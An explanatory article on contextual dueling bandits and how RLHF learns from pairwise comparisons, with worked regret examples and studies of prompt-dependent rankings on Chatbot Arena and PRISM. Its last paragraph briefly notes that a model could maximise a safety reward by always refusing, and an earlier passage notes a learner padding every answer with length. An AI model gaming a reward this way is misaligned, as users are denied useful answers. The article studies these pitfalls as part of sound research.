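# Contextual dueling bandits and prompt-dependent preferences in learning from comparisons

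## What does a system learn from comparisons, and what is a dueling bandit?

A contextual dueling bandit is a machine learning problem in which a learner sees a context, offers two options and finds out only which one won, without a score for either. Computer scientists first worked on problems of this kind for search engines. Developers of chat assistants use the same structure when they show a person two responses to a prompt, have the person pick the better one, and train the assistant on many thousands of such choices. The problem includes a context, in this case the prompt, because a good response to one prompt is seldom a good response to another.

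### Training a language model on comparisons

A training example might start with the prompt x, "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue." A language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, writes two responses. Response a compares sunlight to a box of crayons and says that air scatters the blue crayon the most. Response b gives a physicist's explanation, with wavelengths and a formula. An annotator, someone the developer pays to judge responses, picks a. The stored record contains the prompt, both responses and the choice, but no score for either response and usually no reason for the choice.

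Developers use such records to improve a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. The usual procedure starts from a language model already trained on a large body of text and a smaller set of example responses that people wrote. This model is the reference policy, π₀. A policy is a rule that maps each prompt to a response or to a probability distribution over responses. The developers sample two or more responses from π₀ for each of many prompts, and annotators compare them.

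The next step is to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r(x, a). It is often a copy of the first model with a new final layer. Training adjusts it so that the responses annotators preferred tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. In the last step, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty that grows as the policy moves away from π₀ keeps the policy near the kind of text that annotators judged and discourages the policy from collapsing into a few stock replies.

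The annotators never see or supply the reward. Developers assume it exists and infer it from the annotators' choices. The theory of dueling bandits deals with which conclusions such choices can support.

### Bandits and regret

The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", an old slang name for a slot machine. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of machines, each with an unknown average payout. In each round, the gambler pulls one arm and sees what that machine pays, but not what the others would have paid.

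The gambler therefore has to choose between exploiting, which means pulling the arm with the best record so far, and exploring, which means pulling some other arm. Exploring may cost money now but can uncover a better machine. A gambler who never explores can get stuck on a mediocre arm after a lucky start, but exploring forever wastes coins on machines already known to be bad.

*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) defines cumulative regret as the expected difference between what the best arm would have earned over all rounds and what the learner earned. Suppose three machines pay 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 coins per pull on average, and a gambler tries each ten times. The expected regret is 0 for the first machine, 1 coin for the second and 3 for the third, for a total of 4. If the gambler then settles on the first machine, regret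 stays at 4. If the second machine happened to pay best during the short trial and the gambler settles there, regret grows by 0.1 coins per round, or 100 coins over the next thousand rounds. A good algorithm explores enough to make that mistake rare, and its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

### From payouts to duels

In 2009 Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, took the payouts away. Their learner has K options. In each round it picks two of them, possibly the same one twice, and learns which won. The probability that option b beats option b′ is 1/2 + ε(b, b′), where ε lies between −1/2 and +1/2. An ε of zero means an even match, and the further ε is from zero the easier it is to tell the two options apart. (Later work often uses the margin 2p − 1, where p is the probability of winning;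 ε is half of it.)

Dueling bandits have no payouts, so regret can't be measured as lost winnings and needs a new definition. Yue and colleagues based theirs on how many users would have preferred the best option to the ones offered. Suppose the best option beats the first of the two chosen options with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.6, so that ε, the margin above 0.5, is 0.2 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Their strong regret is the sum, 0.3. Their weak regret is the smaller value, 0.1, on the view that a user who gets one good option has lost little. Busa-Fekete and colleagues give the average, 0.15, as a common choice. Under all three definitions, exploiting means dueling the best option against itself, which incurs no regret but yields no information, since the outcome is a coin toss.

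Yue and colleagues' algorithm, Interleaved Filter, explores first and exploits afterwards. It keeps one option as the current champion and duels it in rotation with the other remaining options. Once the tally shows with high confidence that a challenger is worse, the algorithm drops that challenger. If a challenger proves better with the same confidence, it becomes the champion and the tallies start afresh. When only one option is left, the algorithm duels it with itself for all remaining rounds. A second version also drops some options that trail the champion without waiting for high confidence.

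The regret depends mostly on how close the leading options are. The number of duels needed to separate two options grows as 1/ε², so a 51–49 split takes about a hundred times as many duels to detect as a 60–40 split. But each showing of the slightly worse option adds regret only in proportion to ε, so the total regret from separating the two grows as 1/ε. For the second version of the algorithm, the expected regret over T rounds is at most of the order of (K/ε) log T, where ε is the gap between the best option and the runner-up. Yue and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The guarantee is strong because the bound grows only logarithmically with T, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles it.

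These results need assumptions about the probabilities. The options must have a single order from best to worst, in which each option beats any lower one more than half the time. This rules out preferences that run in a circle. For any three options in that order, the gap between the first and third must be at least as large as either gap between neighbours, and no larger than their sum. The probabilities must also stay the same from round to round.

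### Why search engines came first

A search engine has many users but very few ratings. Its operator can count clicks, but the counts partly reflect position, because users tend to click results near the top of the page whether or not they are relevant. In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and Joachims (2009) noted that nobody knew how to infer from behaviour that a page of results had a utility of 5.6 to a user, but experiments could establish quite reliably that one page had more utility than another.

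Interleaving made this possible. The engine merges two retrieval functions' rankings for the same query into one list, the user clicks as usual, and the engine credits each click to the ranking that supplied the result. Both rankings get places near the top, so users' habit of clicking there gives neither much of an advantage. Each query becomes a duel between the two functions, without the user having to answer any question. The standard example in Yue and colleagues is a search system newly installed on a company's internal network, with K built-in retrieval functions, one of which suits that company's documents best. Every query the system handles with a bad function gives an employee worse results, so regret was a more natural measure than the number of comparisons alone.

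Yue and Joachims studied the case where the options form a continuous space, such as all settings of the weights in a ranking formula. Their algorithm makes a small random change to the current weights, holds a duel between the old and new weights, and moves in the direction of the change if the new weights win. They tested it with simulated users on queries from a real web-search dataset. The program drew each winner at random, with probabilities computed from the relevance labels in the data. The simulation supports the claim that the algorithm works when users behave as the model assumes. Evidence on whether real users behave that way comes from studies of clicks.

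Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, tracked the eye movements of people using a search engine and compared their clicks with manual relevance judgments. The clicks were informative but biased, which made them hard to interpret as absolute judgments, but relative preferences derived from the same clicks were reasonably accurate on average. Any single comparison could still be wrong, and a dueling bandit allows for this by treating each outcome as random, with some probability of either option winning.

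Researchers have since tested interleaving in commercial search. *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation* (2012) uses data from two major commercial search engines and a retrieval system for scientific literature. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports ten online experiments in which Amazon's version of the method was 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests, the usual practice of showing different versions to different groups of users and comparing the totals. The figure is the company's own and concerns shopping searches. Amazon's version also includes a correction for bias, so interleaving alone does not remove every distortion.

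### The Bradley–Terry model

A table of win probabilities is enough to define a dueling bandit, but it becomes unwieldy as options multiply: a hundred options make 4,950 pairs. The Bradley–Terry model replaces the table with one number per option. In the form that Yue and colleagues use, each option i has a positive strength μᵢ, and it beats option j with probability μᵢ/(μᵢ + μⱼ). If one writes each strength as e raised to the power of a reward and includes the prompt, the formula becomes

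p(a beats b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The probability that annotators prefer response a to response b depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the difference is zero, the probability is 0.5. If a's reward is 2 higher, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88. Annotators would then pick a in about 88 of 100 comparisons, and the 12 choices of b would be consistent with the model.

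The model also satisfies the conditions that Interleaved Filter needs. For example, suppose three options have rewards 2, 1 and 0. Each beats the next with probability 0.73, so ε is 0.23, and the first beats the third with probability 0.88, so ε is 0.38. These values meet the conditions because 0.38 is more than 0.23 and less than 0.23 + 0.23 = 0.46.

RLHF uses the same formula to fit the reward model. For each record, the training procedure computes the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's actual choice. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the current rewards favour a by 2 and the annotator chose a, the loss is 0.13. If the annotator chose b, the loss is 2.13, and the training step narrows the gap between the two rewards. Over many records, the rewards settle at values that make the observed choices as probable as possible. These estimates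 assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry form. If the choices do not, training still produces reward values, but those values no longer have the same meaning.

### Why developers ask for choices and not for scores

Systems collect choices and reconstruct scores from them, rather than asking annotators for scores directly, because the quality of a response has no natural unit. One annotator's 7 may be another's 5, and the same annotator may grow stricter during the day. Annotators don't need to share a scale to choose between two responses. Yue and colleagues make the same point about the taste of food and the attractiveness of products, which people find hard to grade but easy to compare. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) call user feedback in search and recommendation systems "considerably more reliable" as relative comparisons than as absolute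 labels.

That claim rests on work with clicks, and reading two long responses is a different task from clicking a link. The argument about scales still applies well, but the measured accuracy may not, since two long responses with different faults can be harder to compare than two lists of links. A choice also doesn't record how much better the preferred option was, which a score is at least meant to show.

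The harm done by a comparison also differs between the two settings. In search, a user sees the worse option, and regret measures the harm. Annotators are paid whichever response they see, so a developer who collects comparisons before release cares mainly about how many it takes to find a good policy. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call this setting pure exploration. Every comparison counts the same, however bad the two options are, and only the learner's final recommendation matters.

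### One best option for all occasions

In either setting, the learner in a plain dueling bandit looks for one winner. The win probabilities are fixed, and the learner knows nothing about a round before it chooses. Dudík and colleagues contrast these fixed preferences with preferences that change with the context, which require the learner to find a policy instead of a single option.

In the company search system, a plain dueling bandit can find the function that users prefer overall and still use the wrong one for many queries. Suppose half of all queries are names of colleagues, and on these 80 per cent of users prefer the results of function A to those of function B. The other half are questions about company rules, and there 70 per cent prefer B. Over all queries, A wins 55 per cent of the duels (half of 80 plus half of 30). A dueling bandit with these two options will correctly find that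 A is better overall and use it from then on, even for questions about company rules, where most users prefer B. The regret in those rounds is still zero, because its definition compares A only with options that the engine would use for every query.

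## Why can the better response change with the prompt?

In the company search system, employees preferred one function's results when they searched for a colleague and the other's when they had a question about the rules. Prompts to a language model differ in more ways than search queries do, because a prompt can also include instructions about length, form and audience. A response that follows the instructions in one prompt will often break those in another.

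### What differs from one prompt to the next

The most obvious reason is that different prompts can ask for different things. If the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", the response "Canberra" is better than "Sydney". If the prompt is "What is the largest city in Australia?", "Sydney" is better. The two responses are the same in both cases, so a learner needs the prompt to know which one to offer. With factual questions like these, the preference reverses almost completely, because nearly everyone who knows the answer will pick the same response.

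Prompts also differ in the format or length they call for. "Yes" is enough to answer "Does water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain? Answer yes or no," but it is useless for "Why does water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain?", which needs a few sentences about air pressure. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human preference judgments, rate length against what the prompt leads a reader to expect, so a response to one prompt can count as verbose while an equally long response to another counts as succinct.

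A prompt may state who the reader is. "Tell my seven-year-old what a prime number is" and "Define a prime number for a university algebra course" have the same subject, but a good response to one is a poor response to the other. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, describe such cases using the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "basic" value judgments, which are supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" ones, which are not. They argue that many, perhaps most, of the judgments developers collect from annotators are non-basic. For example, the better response to a technical question may depend on the user's education, and the better response to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor.

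To test whether language models can follow such reversals, researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 judgments in pairs. Each pair covers the same prompt and the same two responses, but the stated context differs and the preference flips. In one pair, a student wants a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. If the essay is for a nutrition class, the response about vitamins and the dish's history is better, and if it is for a business competition, the response about sales is better. Without the context, no judge can do better than chance on these pairs. Given a sentence describing which features mattered, GPT-4 Turbo picked the labelled response 90 per cent of the time. People who checked 100 samples agreed with the labels in 97 per cent of cases, which suggests that people recognise a reversal once they know the context. The check can't show how often ordinary prompts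 produce a reversal, because the researchers designed every pair to contain one.

The better response also depends on the stakes. A response that begins by telling the user to ask a pharmacist suits "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood thinner?" but not "Can I put cinnamon in my coffee?" High stakes can outweigh a user's general preference. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models given a cue that the user liked short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cut its median answer from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it kept fell from 88 to 70 per cent. GPT-6 Luna shortened its answers less, and its share fell only from 97 to 94 per cent. An 84-word answer may be better for a casual question, but not for a decision that depends on an item it left out. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that remember their users' preferences, keeps the request and the preference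 fixed and changes only the situation, so that following the preference is right in one version and wrong in the other.

When stakes are high, comparisons can also be a poor guide to which response is better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined judgments on clinical prompts and found that winning responses were systematically longer than losing ones, and that judges tended to prefer responses with lower safety ratings. A learner trained on those comparisons would learn what the judges preferred, which differs from what would be safest for a patient.

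### Plain or technical

A small example shows what a learner loses by ignoring the prompt. Suppose half of all prompts are requests for an explanation for a child and half are requests for a formal definition. The learner can choose a plain response or a technical one. The plain response beats the technical one with probability 0.9 on the first kind of prompt and 0.2 on the second.

As in the search example, a learner that doesn't record the prompt sees only the pooled probability:

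p(plain beats technical) = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.55.

It therefore always answers plainly.

Now let this policy duel one that reads the prompt, and so answers child's prompts plainly and requests for a definition technically. On the child's prompts both policies give the plain response, and each wins half the time. On the others, the blind policy's plain response meets a technical one and wins with probability 0.2. Overall, the blind policy wins with probability

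½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.35,

so it loses 65 per cent of the comparisons.

Collecting more labels doesn't help. After 100 comparisons, the learner's 95 per cent confidence interval for the pooled figure runs from about 45 to 65 per cent, so the data may not yet show that plain answers are ahead. After 10,000 comparisons the interval is 54 to 56 per cent, and after a million it is 54.9 to 55.1. The estimate is correct and increasingly precise, but the learner still answers plainly and loses 65 per cent of its duels with the other policy.

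If the learner had recorded the kind of prompt with each of the first 100 results, 50 of each kind, those results would have been enough to show that the better response depends on the prompt. The interval for the plain response's win rate would be roughly 82 to 98 per cent on child's prompts and 9 to 31 per cent on definitions, both well away from 50. Without the kind of prompt recorded, even a million more results could not show this difference.

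The blind learner's choice also depends on the mix of prompts. If a share s of them are requests for a child's explanation, the pooled probability that the plain response wins is 0.2 + 0.7s, which passes one half when s is 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If the share drops from 50 to 40 per cent, the plain response wins only 48 per cent of comparisons overall, and the learner switches to technical answers for every prompt, including requests for a child's explanation. Nobody's preferences have changed, and the policy that reads the prompt still chooses the same response for each kind of prompt.

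### Human votes on models

The largest public body of evidence on this comes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a website where users type a prompt, see responses from two language models side by side and vote for one. The site's overall leaderboard gives each language model a single score, based on the Bradley–Terry model. Like the blind learner, the calculation uses only which model beat which and ignores what the prompts asked for.

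In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick and colleagues (2025) let the scores vary with the prompt. They trained a language model that takes a prompt and outputs Bradley–Terry coefficients, which predict how people would vote on that prompt and so produce a leaderboard specific to it. They report that, on Chatbot Arena data, these leaderboards captured differences in performance that the averaged one missed. They also built a router, a program that uses these predictions to choose which model answers each prompt. In January 2025 it ranked first on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. If a single model had been best on every prompt, a router could at most have matched it.

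First place alone is weak evidence, though, because a few votes can decide it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003 per cent of the total, moved one version of GPT-4 ahead of another into first place. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much smaller model. A difference of one or two places between kinds of prompt could easily be chance, so the evidence for prompt dependence has to come from larger differences in rank.

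Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, found that the ranking of models varies with the type of prompt. They took 135,634 votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025, and sorted the prompts into 400 narrow topics and 53 broader categories. For each category they ranked the models by win rate and compared the result with the overall ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage, but it was 0.76 for quick factual questions, 0.70 for building web pages, and 0.60 for processing and analysing data. None of the eight Claude models in the dataset ranked in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The model minimax-m1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, where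 it won 138 comparisons and lost 30.

Some of this spread is noise. A category with few votes can rank the models differently from the overall ranking even if their true order is the same. Some votes also carry little information. More than 1,000 prompts in the dataset are only greetings, such as "hi there", and users still chose a winner in 79 per cent of them. But the mathematics result is hard to attribute to chance. Jung and colleagues found that minimax-m1's win rate on mathematics prompts differed from its win rate elsewhere by more than eight standard errors.

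The mix of prompts also affects the overall ranking here, as in the plain-or-technical example. About 30 per cent of the prompts in this dataset concern programming and software development. A site with the same models but fewer programmers among its users could produce a different leaderboard.

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, dealt with the noise directly. They used the same release of votes, so their results are not an independent confirmation, but they asked which differences in rank the votes can support. They kept ten well-known models and described each prompt by ten tags, such as code, creativity and mathematics. The score of model i on prompt x is

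θᵢ(x) = β₀ᵢ + x · βᵢ,

where x is a list of ten zeros and ones showing which tags apply. Each model thus has a base score, β₀ᵢ, and an adjustment for every tag. As in any Bradley–Terry model, only the differences between scores matter, so the researchers computed confidence intervals for those differences and worked out which ranks remained possible for each model.

The table gives results for four of the models on prompts with a single tag. Each cell shows the estimated rank out of ten, followed by its 95 per cent confidence interval.

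| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–7) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1–1) | 2 (1–7) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 1 (1–7) |
| Amazon Nova-pro | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10–10) | 8 (2–10) | 9 (7–10) |

Most of the confidence ranges for the models' ranks are wide. For mathematics, the votes aren't enough to tell which of the top three models is best. But Qwen-Max ranked somewhere in the top four on code and no higher than sixth on prompts tagged for specificity. The contrast was sharper when the researchers combined tags. Grok-4 came last on complex coding prompts and first on creative ones, and in both cases the range included no other rank. These combined results depend on the assumption that the effects of tags add up. The full analysis also has 100 ranges, so at 95 per cent confidence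 up to five could be expected to miss the true rank.

Avelar Menendez and colleagues used an older set of about 55,000 votes to rank five models by prompt length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). For prompts of fewer than 14 tokens, GPT-4-1106 clearly ranked first and Vicuna-7b last. For prompts of more than 1,127 tokens, the researchers could not determine the order of any of the five from the votes. This uncertainty is not evidence that the models are equally good.

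These votes have another limitation, which collecting more of them would not remove. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) points out that the voters are anonymous and that the language of the prompt is the only sign of which group a voter belongs to. People who ask for code may have different tastes from people who ask for stories, so some of the variation by prompt may come from differences between voters. This matters when explaining why the ranking changes, but hardly matters when choosing a model for coding prompts, since those prompts will come from the same kind of people. Arena has moved towards separate rankings. After analysing more than 4 million prompts to image generators, it concluded that a single global leaderboard "no longer captures the full picture".

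### Human ratings of responses

A model's rank on coding prompts is an average over its responses to many requests, while a reward model scores one response to one prompt. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) cautions that a failure found in scores for whole models may not apply to reward models. More direct evidence comes from people who judged several responses to the same prompt.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in PRISM, a public dataset. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the researchers compared ratings only within a prompt, so a generous rater or an easy question could not affect the result. They measured twelve features of each response and estimated how much an increase of one standard deviation in each feature added to the rating. A standard deviation here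 is the typical amount by which responses to the same prompt differed on that feature.

Length had the strongest association, at 5.6 points. Relevance to the prompt added 3.7 points and coherence 1.6, while refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers subtracted 2.1. These weights shifted with the prompt. Length counted for 1.7 points more in conversations about controversial topics, and for 1.4 more with each additional standard deviation of prompt length. In the controversial conversations, relevance counted for 1.4 points less and the penalty for refusals was 1.2 points smaller. Chen and colleagues added this part of the analysis after writing their plan and call it exploratory.

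### Qualities that help on nearly every prompt

The same figures also support an objection to this argument. The weights in PRISM changed in size, but the reported shifts were too small to turn a good feature into a bad one. Relevance, for example, counted for less on controversial topics but still made a response better. If accuracy and clarity improve a response under nearly every prompt, a single score for each response might explain most preferences, with the prompt adding a minor correction.

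Other data support this. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that annotators' preferences for most traits were similarly strong across three preference datasets, including PRISM and votes from Chatbot Arena. The exceptions mainly concerned manner and caution. Arena voters, unlike annotators in the other two datasets, didn't favour polite responses. They also showed roughly no preference for responses that were less harmful or that raised ethical considerations. Among the ten models that Avelar Menendez and colleagues ranked, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were in the top five under every tag, so either would be a reasonable choice for a developer who had to pick one model for all prompts.

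A prompt-free score can be good enough if the preference never reverses between prompts. Suppose a response that breaks off in mid-sentence loses to its finished version 95 per cent of the time on some prompts and 70 per cent on others. One score per response will give the wrong size for the gap on most prompts but will always rank the finished version higher. In the plain-or-technical example the preference reverses, so any fixed pair of scores gives the wrong ranking on half the prompts.

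A prompt-free score can capture defects that are visible in the response alone. For example, the coherence measure that Chen and colleagues used counts cut-off endings, heavy repetition and passages where the model makes up the user's next message. A score could also penalise false statements that are plainly false without the prompt.

Nearly everyone wants accuracy, but which response is accurate generally depends on the prompt. "Canberra" is the right answer to one question about Australia and the wrong answer to another, so a score that ignores the question cannot reward accuracy there. Relevance depends on the prompt by definition, and Chen and colleagues had to compare each response with its prompt to measure it. People can therefore agree on a criterion for every prompt while the response that meets it changes from one prompt to the next. Clarity is an intermediate case, because a garbled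 sentence is unclear to everyone but a formal definition is clear only to some readers.

Voters often prefer one response to a mathematics prompt even when both are correct. Jung and colleagues used two language models to mark responses to prompts with a definite answer, and kept the 2,143 pairs on which the models' marks agreed. In 23 per cent of the pairs, one response was right and the other wrong. Voters chose the right one 74 per cent of the time, though they often chose wrongly on calculations that need precision, such as taxes and discount rates. In 67 per cent of the pairs both responses were right, and voters still picked a winner in more than half of those. An automated tagger labelled 50 per cent of the winning responses concise and 48 per cent elaborate, so neither style was consistently preferred across mathematics prompts.

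A trait that wins on average can also be the wrong thing to learn. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a method for finding such cases before training. It groups responses by topic, measures which traits the preference labels favour or penalise within each group, and keeps only the effects that have the same direction in both halves of the data. Developers can then see whether the labels reward a trait only where it makes sense or almost everywhere. In PRISM, length is the obvious candidate for such a trait, since it had the largest weight of the twelve features. A learner that favoured length on every prompt would add a paragraph about air pressure to its answer even when the prompt asked for yes or no.

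## How does a contextual dueling bandit describe the problem?

A contextual dueling bandit divides learning from comparisons into rounds, each with its own prompt. In the protocol that Dudík and colleagues introduced, a round has four steps:

1. A prompt x arrives, and the learner reads it.
2. The learner picks two responses, a and b.
3. Someone compares them, and the learner finds out which one won. This result is a single bit of information.
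4. The learner updates its estimates, and the next round begins.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, matched most of the elements of this protocol to parts of language-model training:

| In the bandit | In language-model training |
|---|---|
| Context | The prompt, with any instructions in it |
| Two actions | Two responses, usually sampled from the model in training |
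| Result of the duel | The annotator's choice |
| Policy | The language model |
| Policy class | All the models that training could produce |
| Update | Fitting a reward model to the choices and adjusting the language model, or adjusting the language model directly |

In the plain-or-technical example, let g be the learner's current estimate of how much higher the plain response's reward is on a child's prompt. If the plain response wins, a training step on the Bradley–Terry loss raises g in proportion to 1 − σ(g), the estimated probability that the technical response would win. If the technical response wins, the step lowers g in proportion to σ(g). When g is 2.2, σ(g) is 0.9, so a win for the plain response raises g by 0.1 units and a win for the technical response lowers it by 0.9. If the plain response wins nine times in ten, the increases and decreases cancel, and g stays near 2.2.

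The bandit learner updates after every comparison, but in actual training, developers usually collect a large batch of comparisons between updates. Liu and colleagues note that earlier methods typically went through the loop only once or a few times. Much of the theory also assumes a short list of K actions, whereas a language model can write more responses than anyone could compare.

### Where the preferences come from

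The four steps don't specify what determines the win probabilities. Researchers usually assume either that a hidden reward generates the preferences or that each prompt has its own table of preference probabilities with no underlying reward.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, assume a hidden reward r(x, a) and the Bradley–Terry model. Every prompt then has at least one best response, meaning one with the highest reward. A developer can also score a response without comparing it to another, which is convenient for reinforcement learning.

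But the reward assumption rules out many possible preferences. Suppose a beats b 73 per cent of the time, and b beats c equally often. Then a must beat c 88 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If annotators choose a over c only 60 per cent of the time, no set of rewards fits all three results. A limited reward range rules out more preferences. Xiong and colleagues let rewards run from 0 to 1, so no response can win more than σ(1), or 73 per cent, of its comparisons with another. The 90 per cent preference in the plain-or-technical example needs a range of at least 2.2.

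Dudík and colleagues model preferences without using a reward. Each round has a prompt and a hidden table that gives the margin of every response over every other. The only restriction is that the margin of a over b is the negative of the margin of b over a. Two rounds with the same prompt can have different tables, for instance because different users are judging. In *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021) therefore try to learn the average table for each prompt.

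Any reward function produces such a table, but many tables do not correspond to any reward function. For example, the table can show that a beats c only 60 per cent of the time, or that c beats a. The drawback is that some prompts may have no response that beats all the others, and a policy has no score of its own, only a win rate against another policy. Regret must therefore be defined using win probabilities. Dudík and colleagues measure it against the best single policy in the class, while Saha and Krishnamurthy measure it against the strongest opponent in each round. Like many reward-based methods, Saha and Krishnamurthy's method requires realizability, which means that the true function, whether a reward or a table, must be among the functions that the learner can fit.

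Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) trained language models under both assumptions in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, using comparisons between whole simulated conversations. In one task, the model played a teacher, and Google's Gemini Ultra judged which of two lessons was better. The judge's average preference for the model trained without a reward over the one trained with a fitted reward was 86 per cent at 3 billion parameters and 71 per cent at a smaller size.

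Another task in the same work provides evidence against blaming the damage on a false reward assumption. In that task the model sold cars, and the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, with the sale price as the reward. When both methods learned from a fixed set of preference data, the method without a reward still did better, with an average price of 58.6 on the task's scale against 53.2 for the method with a fitted reward. Part of the advantage may arise because the method without a reward keeps comparing the model with its own current version, while the fitted reward stays fixed throughout training.

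### Regret for two responses

With a hidden reward, regret has a simple definition. Let a* be the best response to prompt x. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, define the regret of a round in which the learner shows a and b as

R = 2r(x, a*) − r(x, a) − r(x, b).

This is the shortfall of a plus the shortfall of b. In the company search system, a learner that used one option for everything had zero regret. It no longer does here, because the best response a* can change with every prompt.

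In the plain-or-technical example, the plain response wins 90 per cent of the time on a child's prompt, so its reward is higher than the technical response's by ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. On a request for a definition, it wins 20 per cent of the time, so the difference is ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39. The table lists the regret per round for each pair the learner could show, assuming half the prompts are of each kind.

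| Responses shown | Child's prompt | Definition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plain | 0 | 2.77 | 1.39 |
| One of each | 2.20 | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| Two technical | 4.39 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Two of the better kind for the prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that always shows two plain responses loses 1.39 per round on average. Its total regret is about 1,390 after a thousand rounds and 1.39 million after a million, because its average loss per round never falls.

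Showing one response of each kind adds more regret per round, but the results are informative. Suppose a learner does this for 100 rounds, half with each kind of prompt, and records the kind of each prompt. Its regret reaches 179, and by then it almost certainly knows which kind of response suits which kind of prompt. If it then shows two responses of the better kind for each prompt, its regret stays at 179. The learner that always answers plainly passes 179 after about 130 rounds.

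This definition counts both responses because the user often has to look at the worse one too, as in search. Liu and colleagues use half of R, which is the average shortfall of the two responses. This changes the scale but not which learner does better.

Zhang and colleagues give another reason that applies even when only the first response matters. Suppose the learner always shows an excellent response a next to a very poor b. If the reward gap is 6, a wins 99.75 per cent of the time, and if it is 8, a wins 99.97 per cent. In either case a would probably win all of a hundred comparisons, so the learner would find out little about the size of the gap. This cannot happen when R is small, because the gap between a and b is the difference between their shortfalls. Neither shortfall is negative, so the gap can be no larger than their sum, which is R. A learner that keeps both responses good therefore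 makes comparisons that are close enough to be informative.

Liu and colleagues also adapt strong regret, a measure based on win probabilities, from plain dueling bandits by comparing against the best response to each prompt. Two plain responses to a request for a definition have a strong regret of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, or 0.3 on average over both kinds of prompt. The maximum is 1, so a terrible response adds hardly more regret than a bad one. Doubling a response's reward gap from 4 to 8 doubles its contribution to reward-based regret, but raises its probability of losing to a* only from 98.2 to 99.97 per cent.

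### Good answers during training or a good model afterwards

Cumulative regret counts every response the learner shows, so a developer who cares only about the finished model needs a different measure. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses simple regret, which is the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the policy the learner finally outputs. In the running example, a model that always answers plainly has a simple regret of 0.69, half of 1.39, because it gives one response per prompt instead of two. The learner that spent 100 rounds on mixed pairs has a simple regret of zero. Its earlier regret of 179 doesn't count, but the developer still pays for 100 annotations.

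In most preference training, paid annotators make the comparisons, so the quality of the final policy is the better goal. But as Liu and colleagues point out, low cumulative regret is the right goal when the comparisons come from people using the product. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows users two responses to choose between, and both should be good.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the choice of goal matters in practice. They trained models to write summaries, using a reward model in place of human annotators, and represented the learner's uncertainty with a set of plausible reward estimates. One strategy drew estimates from this set at random and showed the responses that scored highest under them. It produced the best responses during training, but the final model improved more slowly. Another strategy showed the pair of responses on which the estimates disagreed most, and it produced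 the worst responses during training. The final model improved fastest with a mixed strategy, which chose one response that looked good and another that made the result of the duel as uncertain as possible under the estimates.

A separate training phase can also let the learner choose the prompts as well as the responses, as in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023). The goal is to do well after training on prompts that the learner cannot choose.

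Developers rarely want the policy with the highest reward and nothing else. Xiong and colleagues score a final policy π by

J(π) = average reward − η × KL(π, π₀),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the reference policy π₀, and η sets the size of the penalty. They give the example of a reward for safety, which a model could maximise by always refusing to answer.

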